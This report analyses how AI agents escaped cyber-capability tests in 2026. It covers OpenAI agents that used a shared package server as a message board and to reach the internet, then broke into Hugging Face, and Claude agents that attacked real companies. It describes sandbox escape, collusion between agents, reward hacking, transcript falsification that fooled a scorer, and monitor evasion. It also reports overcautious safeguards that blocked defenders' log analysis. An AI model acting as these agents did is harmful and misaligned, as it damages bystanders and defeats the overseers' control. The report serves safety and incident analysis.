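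Some of the laboratory's fake services had to be convincing. Spam programs would stop if the fake mail server gave the wrong greeting, so Kreibich and colleagues had it fetch the greeting from the real server and repeat it.

Blocking traffic by default prevented attacks in 2008, when the team was studying Storm, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet). The laboratory blocked everything except command traffic from Storm's relay machines, even though articles at the time often said these machines did nothing malicious themselves. The researchers then saw someone trying to use the relays to plant malicious code in web pages. Rules based on the published articles would have allowed those attacks.

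In 2009 the laboratory made a small exception to its general block and let one spam program send a single test message to a Google mail server. A public blacklist of suspected spammers soon listed the laboratory's addresses, because Google had recognised an unusual word in the program's greeting. When the team noticed the listing, it stopped allowing even test messages that looked harmless. OpenAI's package service was also an exception to a general block, but a much larger one.

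Researchers commonly share malware samples in password-protected archives so that nobody runs one by accident. In a paper, they can also identify a sample by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Anyone who already has the sample can then check the work, and other readers don't get the malware from the paper.

Many laboratories described their precautions poorly, if they took any. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, a 2012 review by Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, including two of GQ's creators, examined 36 papers from 2006 to 2011. Containment was relevant to 28 of them, and 71% of those did not describe any. Papers from the leading conferences were only slightly better, at 64%. Some researchers may have had good containment and not thought it worth mentioning, but readers could not tell. Only 11% of the 36 papers listed exactly which samples the researchers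 had used.

At least one group stopped analysing new malware samples because it decided that it could not contain its experiment well enough. Kreibich and colleagues recount that the makers of Botlab, a system for studying spam, worried that even a harmless-looking message might cause other infected machines to send harmful traffic.

GQ's makers had no tool for verifying that their containment rules worked as intended. They also assumed that malware could not break out of a virtual machine. That was probably reasonable for the spam programs of the time, but it would be a poor assumption for agents like the ones that got out of OpenAI's tests.

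### When malware recognises the laboratory

Some malware stops behaving normally when it detects a sandbox, as Hutchins suspected WannaCry did. Malware can recognize a laboratory by its virtual machines, so GQ also ran samples on ordinary physical computers.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often malware hides its behaviour from analysts. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) collects earlier estimates that disagree widely. In 2008, Chen and colleagues found that 39% of samples hid their behaviour from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs, but only 4% did so in a virtual machine. One study found techniques aimed specifically at a sandbox called Anubis in 0.03% of 901,294 samples submitted to it, while another found that about 26% of its samples tried to evade Anubis. The studies did not all measure the same thing, and the 2021 paper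 also attributes the disagreement to small datasets and unclear methods. A researcher who sees a sample do nothing still can't conclude that it is harmless.

Rossow and colleagues advise researchers to consider giving malware internet access because many samples don't show what they do without it. They also call for containment that at least redirects spam and attempts to infect other machines, and that suppresses attempts to flood other computers with traffic. AISI put its agents online for a similar reason. GQ's practice of watching what a program tried to do, then allowing one narrow kind of traffic at a time, seems a better model than choosing between full access and none.

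Malware that wrongly identifies its environment as a laboratory usually does nothing, and the researcher loses an observation. The same mistake is more dangerous in an AI agent, which may attack a real company if it is on the real internet but concludes that it is still in a test. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents encouraged agents to make this mistake.

### People who never agreed to take part

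Rules of engagement protect the client and the testers, who can read the rules and refuse to sign, but bystanders don't have that choice. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) is meant to protect bystanders too. It adapts to computing the Belmont Report of 1979, the standard American statement of ethics for research on people.

The Menlo Report gives four principles. Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to, and it also covers people who are affected by the research without being its targets. Beneficence means weighing harms against benefits and reducing the harms. Justice requires a fair spread of burdens and benefits, so researchers should not single out a group because it is convenient. Respect for law and public interest means that researchers should check the law, be open about their methods and answer for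 what they do.

American research rules protect "human subjects", so a study of computers may escape ethical review even if it could hurt people. The main change in *The Menlo Report* is to base review on whether the work has the potential to harm humans. A capability evaluation of a hacking agent would meet that test, although it studies no humans.

Researchers can't get advance consent from strangers they might harm by accident, so the report recommends thinking through worst cases and keeping a list of people to notify. If reaching every victim is impractical, researchers may be able to notify a service provider that can act on the victims' behalf.

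The report is less convincing on how much accidental harm to accept. It gives the example of a researcher whose live malware might infect other people's computers despite several layers of protection, and says ethics boards should judge this risk in light of the crashes and infections that users encounter anyway. But a laboratory isn't entitled to add to the harm from malware just because people already suffer from it. The argument is even weaker for an advanced AI agent, which may harm people in ways that no ordinary criminal could.

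The report also recommends no mechanism for enforcing the principles, and it acknowledges that ethics boards often have too little computing expertise to recognise a risky study. When the US Department of Homeland Security asked for comments on the principles, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2012) urged it to follow federal privacy laws rather than adopt non-binding, unenforceable principles. That criticism would apply equally to an AI developer's promise to follow the principles.

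### What a tester's certificate shows

Clients need a way to judge whether an outside tester is fit to attack their systems. CREST, a non-profit body that began in Britain, accredits testing companies and sets exams for individual testers. To accredit a company, CREST reviews how it works, including how it handles clients' data. Some of the exams require candidates to attack a prepared network within a time limit. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs a separate scheme, CHECK, to approve companies that test government systems and critical infrastructure. Each CHECK test must have a qualified team leader, and the testers must have security clearance.

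A certificate shows that somebody had certain skills on the day of the exam. Accreditation shows that the tester's employer has sensible procedures and that clients can complain to an outside body. Neither shows that a particular test was well planned. Scarfone and colleagues prefer experience on working systems to classroom or laboratory training, and suggest adding a specialist for unusual targets such as industrial control systems. An AI evaluation is unusual in another way, because the evaluator also has to contain the attacker, and an exam in breaking into networks doesn't test that skill.

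The practical exams resemble the capture-the-flag tasks that evaluators give to AI models, and leading models are now very good at those tasks. A high score is evidence of a model's skill but not of its discretion, which vetting and professional codes are meant to address in people.

### Borrowing from biosafety

*The Principle of Containment*, a blog post from the Association for Computing Machinery, compares releasing malware to see what happens to releasing a new virus for the same reason. To prevent microbes from escaping, biology laboratories in the United States work at one of four biosafety levels, according to how dangerous a microbe is, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. At level 1, staff can work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola inside sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits, and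 filters clean the air that leaves the room.

Evaluators could copy biologists in matching precautions to danger before work starts. But biologists usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is when they choose the containment level, whereas a capability evaluation exists to find out how dangerous the model is. Evaluators have to choose containment before they know, so they should plan for a result at the high end of what seems possible. Also, a filter that stops a virus today will stop it tomorrow if staff maintain it, but an agent may spend hours looking for a way through a barrier, and its successor may find one that it missed.

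### What the rules assume about the tester

Scarfone and colleagues consider it critical that every tester reads and understands the rules, and they recommend rereading them during the test. An agent can also read the scope of a test, but it may not stay within it, as Anthropic's task with no in-scope solution showed. CISA's red team also had a target it could not reach, a network containing industrial equipment, and it reported that it had looked for a route and found none. A professional tester can fail at part of a job and still get paid, and so has less reason to cheat than an agent scored only on capturing the flag.

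The stop procedure also depends on testers working at a human pace. For a month-long penetration test, Scarfone and colleagues suggest weekly meetings, with daily reports while the testers are breaking in. Some of the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted only about 10 hours, so a daily report could have arrived after the agent had finished. Having a contact available by phone also helps little if the agent never stops to call.

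The signature page is even harder to adapt to an AI agent. A human tester can lose a certificate, a job or, under computer-crime law, their freedom, and a testing company may have to pay for damage. An agent has none of these things to lose, so someone at the evaluator has to sign instead and answer for thousands of actions that they did not choose and may never have seen.

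## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test. OpenAI had assigned the agents tasks from ExploitGym, where an agent must use one specified flaw in a piece of software to capture a flag. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face instead.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and published a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented separate findings the same day for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

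### The intended containment

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a walled-off environment that can share a computer with others. It controlled network access separately from the containers themselves, so an agent that took over its container should not have been able to get online. The agents in the July test had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work without contact with one another.

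The weak point was the shared package service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that could reach the internet. Agents could write to it and see traces of what other agents had fetched, and until July many runs used the same login. Agents could therefore leave messages for each other there without exploiting a security flaw. Giving each run its own read-only copy of the service would have prevented this, and stocking those copies with packages in advance would have removed the need for an internet connection.

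Two models took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI says the research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that its training encouraged persistence and collaboration between agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test and gave some of them enough compute to run for days.

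### Two months of warnings

Agents first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online documents the agent could not open. After searching at length for a solution, the agent attacked the package service to try to get online. The attack failed, but four days later another agent that lacked a file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own.

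On 26 May, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through the package service. The same day, agents using a different service, which gave some runs limited internet access, found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for reaching other sites. This misuse of Hugging Face accounts came more than six weeks before agents broke into the company's servers in July. OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected.

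Around this time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and saw an agent using the message board. But the leaders who handled the alarm in July did not know about the board or what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The clearest warning came on 27 June, the day after agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service, when a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. Although the responders had most of the important facts, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, though a lack of the right expertise may explain it. The agents carried on for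 another week.

The agents were interrupted only because they overloaded the service, which crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents controlled the service, and took it offline. They rebuilt it, removed the shared login, blocked the flaws they knew about and reported the main one to JFrog. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board.

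OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The repairs had dealt with a broken server, but the benchmark still contained tasks that no model had solved, and the service could still reach the internet. The logs show three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, less than 12 hours after it came online. An attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July.

### From a request for help to a break-in

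That evening, an agent concluded that nobody could solve its task in the intended way and left a note asking other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others, and the group developed rules for pausing or vetoing an action but often ignored them.

On 9 July, agents took over a test environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. They got into Hugging Face by combining login details that users had exposed online with previously unknown flaws in how the company processed uploaded datasets. They went from one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

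Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort real threats from routine alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and shut the agents out on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack spread over a weekend, so slow weekend alerts may have given the agents extra time.

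Chance may also have limited the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why but suspect some outside process ended the runs. The attack was already winding down when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own research network. The table below gives times in UTC.

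| Event | Time | Since agents regained internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach a public website | 8 July, 00:06 | – |
| A Hugging Face server first reveals secrets to an agent | 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 5 hours |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 3 days 16 hours |
| Last recovered action against Hugging Face | 13 July, 14:14 | 5 days 14 hours |
| OpenAI receives an alert about its own network | 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
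| OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | 19 July, 17:37 | 11 days 18 hours |

OpenAI stopped the runs more than five and a half hours after the last alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's storage systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

OpenAI connected its own investigation to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, almost by accident. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's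 package server in its evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

By 23 July, staff had reported that every run involving the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version of the model.

### The damage

The agents ran commands on 41 of the production machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, and they took full control of at least one production server. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also altered one private repository and proposed a change to its code. Hugging Face never released that change. A malicious change in released code could have spread the damage to the company's users.

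Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the agents accessed the contents of only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark (summary reprinted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and checked that its published software was clean.

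Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That seems right, but the agents were careless with what they took. They moved stolen material through public repositories on Hugging Face. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, reports that a security firm copied 510 of the 544 objects it found in two of those repositories, including largely intact stolen files. A criminal watching the repositories could have copied them too.

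The agents also used one account on each of four other services during the attack. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two. Modal says that its platform and the barriers between its customers were not breached. OpenAI (2026) adds in its July statement on the incident that agents accessed a few more accounts during other evaluations, but it does not describe those cases.

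JFrog had to repair its product, Artifactory. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes that list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. An accidental benefit is that other companies that use Artifactory are safer once they install the update. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

### The agents already had the answers

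OpenAI first said the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports a different motive. Within four hours, according to the report, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could cheat on any task in the benchmark by producing the right answer without attacking anything.

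The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, as well as the flag itself. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check, and many of them hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. The agents could have submitted their answers on 9 July for full marks, so the attack did not improve their scores.

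Both explanations involve reward hacking, but they suggest different precautions. Hiding the solutions better would not have helped much, because the agents already had the flags. If the agents had known how little the scorer checked, most would probably have submitted the flags and stopped. OpenAI would then have had inflated scores, which it might not have noticed, instead of a break-in.

Some agents also learned to falsify their transcripts so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These fakes were all small tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI, however, reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may concern different runs or logs. Either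 way, an evaluator can't rely on a transcript if the agent can interfere with the system that records it.

### What the figures show about causes

Impossible tasks seem to have started much of the trouble. The 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. To compare solved and unsolved tasks directly, divide each group's share of the discussed tasks by the number of tasks in it:

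(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

This large difference does not prove that an impossible task makes an agent break out, because agents with easier tasks often finish and stop, which leaves them less time to find the board. Most agents with unsolved tasks probably never used the board. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents of any kind used the board.

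The number of tasks that no model has solved is also an imperfect measure of how many are impossible. Wijk and colleagues report ExploitGym's estimate that an agent cannot exploit 30–40% of the targets through the specified flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model had solved. If the estimate is right, models must have found the correct flags for at least about 70 tasks in some unintended way, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them.

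Agents used the board more at higher reasoning effort. Working longer may make an agent more willing to break rules, or it may only give the agent more chances to come across the board. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving agents solvable and impossible tasks for the same fixed time, and by randomly assigning different time limits.

Agents on the board influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning. Another held back from running unauthorised code there until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But Wijk and colleagues examined only agents that had used the board, so they can't tell how similar agents would have behaved without it.

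Training may have taught the models some of these habits. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set it. The agent took administrator-level control of its environment, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. The model had also trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and the route to the internet were available.

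Rewards for such behaviour could plausibly have contributed to the attack, but the evidence comes from one model's history. That model also became more capable during training, so it may have broken rules more often simply because it had become better at it. A proper test would train a similar model without those rewards and give it the same tasks. OpenAI reports no such comparison, and the independent investigators had agreed not to examine training.

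OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This combination should have been less unexpected, because OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, its staff had seen the message board in both May and June, and its agents had already attacked the package service over an impossible task. OpenAI did not put these facts together before it restarted the tests.

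### Claims made with hindsight

OpenAI now uses AI to monitor its agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. OpenAI says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, because agents discussed their plans openly and their reasoning would have given a monitor plenty of evidence.

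But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this claim, because it had improved its methods for reviewing old runs specifically to find the behaviour involved in the incident. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the new system produces, and staff who receive too many will start to ignore them. Agents had been online for more than three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, so an alarm one day before the breach could still have come two days after their escape.

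An earlier alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff received an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. Under a new rule, staff should pause a run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This rule may therefore matter more than the monitor.

OpenAI's claim that its commercial safeguards can cut such behaviour more than a hundredfold also warrants some caution. The technical report attributes the reduction to the instructions and tooling of ChatGPT in one place and to those of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another. The Codex experiments were preliminary, and the word "can" does not specify how often the reduction is that large.

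Even a hundredfold reduction would leave some risk in a test of this size. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would have remained. Seven agents could not have organised the same collective effort, but a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials that the others used and the first way to extract secrets from the company's servers.

The result is still useful because it came from instructions and tooling rather than a cyber classifier. Evaluators may be able to keep such instructions in place during a capability evaluation without much affecting the agent's ability to attack its assigned target. OpenAI has not said how the instructions changed its models' scores, which evaluators would need to know.

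### What outsiders could check

The independent investigation is more convincing about what the agents did than about why OpenAI failed to stop them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The terms of the investigation also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it responded.

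The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them computing credits, of which they used about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from their report, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The researchers say that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

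The researchers had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to select and summarize it. They could not rule out that it misled them. In one case, it described the agents' proposed change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The counts of agents and messages are probably close to right, because the researchers could check them against the board's records. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on the model's selection and summaries, though the quoted reasoning supports it.

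OpenAI's report leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the company. It does not explain the advice of 27 June, why staff considered it safe to resume testing on 7 July, or why the team that saw forbidden internet access in May failed to alert the right people. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled these early signals.

Before the August report appeared, critics had complained about OpenAI's lack of openness. On 25 July, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to show "radical transparency", release the attack's details and provide $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). The report supplied many of the technical details. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, thought that OpenAI's first statement put publicity ahead of an apology (Straight Arrow's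 *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Several paragraphs of that statement did describe how capable the models were and how customers could apply to use them for defence.

Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. Leaving aside the law, the main difference is that Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its agents. OpenAI also had far more warning, because its staff first saw agents getting online about six weeks before the break-in, while Morris had only hours to react after he released the worm.

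### When commercial models refuse to help

After the attack, Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial AI models to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers could not tell a defender from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The company says the model helped it finish in hours an analysis that usually takes days. The team reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Running the model in-house also kept those credentials from leaving the company.

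The agents were running on models whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for a test. At the time, Hugging Face thought the attackers might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Safeguards delayed the people investigating the attack, although they had not restrained the attack itself.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. This advice is easier to follow for an AI company with its own powerful computers than for a hospital or a small business. Hugging Face does not want developers to remove safeguards from commercial models, and doing so would be a bad idea because criminals could paste in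 the same logs and ask how to make the attack work better.

Another solution is to give vetted defenders more access to models for security work. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that does this, but defenders would need to enrol before an attack for the access to help in the first hours of the response. OpenAI's cyber classifiers hindered even the independent investigators when they began examining the transcripts on the company's premises. They could not do the work until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers.

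## A contractor's test network left connected to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet. In 2026, agents from four developers, including OpenAI, also got online during tests built by a single contractor, Irregular, but in those tests the connection was already open. Irregular is a security company that tests unreleased models for several leading developers. It has offices in Israel and the United States, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

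On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and by the next day had identified three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic reports that the two organisations it initially managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

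### An invented company with a real website

The most damaging of the three incidents began when Irregular wrote a scenario about a fictional company whose name matched the address of a real website. In the scenario, a malicious employee tries to get into the medium-sized company's database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check that the names they invent don't belong to anyone, but this time they missed the little-known website.

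Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the simulated company and failed to find the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the real company instead. This happened in four separate runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent downloaded the email addresses of all the site's users, read some of their chat histories and deleted a user account. It continued until the site stopped responding.

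The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which found a route to the internet within about 30 actions. It decided to publish a malicious software package in a public registry and wait for the fictional company to install it. The agent spent most of the next 1,400 actions trying to open an account with the registry. It needed an email address, thought it needed a phone number to get one, and tried to find money to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider that the registry had not blocked.

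The package was public for less than an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. By then, 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked login details in the process, and the agent used them to enter the firm's live database. The agent had not known the firm existed when it published the package. It was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time.

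In the third incident, the test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, as configured, while an internal research model was still working on the task. The model searched for the missing target and scanned roughly 9,000 other machines. It assumed some neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets, tried to get into several, and succeeded with one, which belonged to an unrelated company.

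Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August while it was gathering transcripts for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task with the command provided for that, but an error in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times. While exploring, it also took administrator-level control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

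In three of the four incidents, the agent left the test after it had failed to reach or defeat its assigned target. Impossible tasks contributed to OpenAI's July incident in a similar way. Two of the tasks in the four incidents became impossible only after the run began, so checking beforehand that each task had a solution would not have caught them.

### What the agents did when the targets looked real

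Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company, and it carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. To find out why, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with small changes. Adding a record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference, and the agent still acted against the site in about two-thirds of replays. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the agent only read from the site without changing anything. A direct instruction to stay out cut it to zero. The agent seems to have accepted that the company was real and assumed that it had permission.

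Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the system date was in 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When security scanners began to install the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the simulation.

Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized that the system was real by showing each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions. In replays starting just before the agent committed to its plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which the agent said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the agent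 went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet kept it from publishing the package by that route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The agent stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the scope came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A sentence about scope at the top of a prompt may therefore have lost its effect long before the end of a run with almost 1,900 actions.

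The research model made more effort to determine whether the internet was real. It ran experiments but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. Much later, it found the name of a real company in the systems it had entered, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

That stop looks less reassuring after replays in which Anthropic restarted the model from the same point and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of attempts. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If a model that fails to stop once is likely to fail again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

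Instructions that offered a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty worked much better. In every replay, the research model used the command within four turns of finding its target gone. This precaution takes little effort, though the January incident shows why testers should check that the command works.

### Why three incidents can't show a trend

In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of its three models had stopped on its own, and said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. More importantly, it also warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

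The three models had different tasks and saw different evidence. Opus 4.7 found a website that shared a name with its assigned target, which gave it a reason to think the site was in scope, while the research model found a company with no connection to the exercise. We therefore can't tell how either would have behaved in the other's place. Three models are also too few to show whether a model's age matters. If age made no difference and exactly one of the three stopped, it would be the newest a third of the time. The four Opus 4.7 runs add little because they all involved the same model, task and website.

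The January incident also doesn't fit the trend from older to newer models. The model that tried to quit eight times was the oldest of the four, although it never questioned whether it was allowed to attack the machines it found.

For a fairer comparison, Anthropic gave different models the same capture-the-flag task, which had no solution inside the scope. Mythos 5 did much worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but the older Opus 4.7 did better than all three, taking a severely harmful action in only 22% of runs. In a separate test, Opus 4.7 tried to get out of a sandbox in 48% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The newest models therefore did better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but better than Opus 4.7 only on the sandbox test.

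### One run in 23,500

Anthropic's July review found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six were the attacks on the company with the matching name.

A failure this rare would probably not show up in a trial of a few hundred runs. But evaluators repeat these tests many thousands of times. If the runs are independent and each has a one-in-23,500 chance of going wrong, the figures are:

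| Number of runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 141,006 | 6 | 99.8% |

Irregular says it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. A round of 5,000 runs would have about a one-in-five chance of including an agent's attack on an outsider.

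The six failures were not fully independent, because one badly chosen name caused four of them. Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives a rate of about one in 47,000. That estimate is loose, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000.

The failure rate also depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic counted every run in which it thought Claude could have got online, and neither company says how many of those runs used the scenario with the matching name. If the number were 1,000, a hypothetical figure, four failures would be a rate of one in 250. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but that figure also averages over good and bad scenarios, so it doesn't show the rate for this one.

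Finally, the review could count only the affected runs it detected. If the six it found were half of them, the real number was 12, or about one in 11,750. The AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts did overlook a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one from January. That brings the known number to seven, out of a total larger than 141,006, but Anthropic does not say how much larger.

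Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found no other case as serious as the four. Most of the scanned transcripts came from other kinds of work, so the overall rate of seven in 481 million, or one in 69 million, is almost useless for estimating the risk in hacking tests.

An AI reviewer can also miss an attack because of the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the agent's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. With the agent's reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The large scan did find all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but its reviewer could still have missed others.

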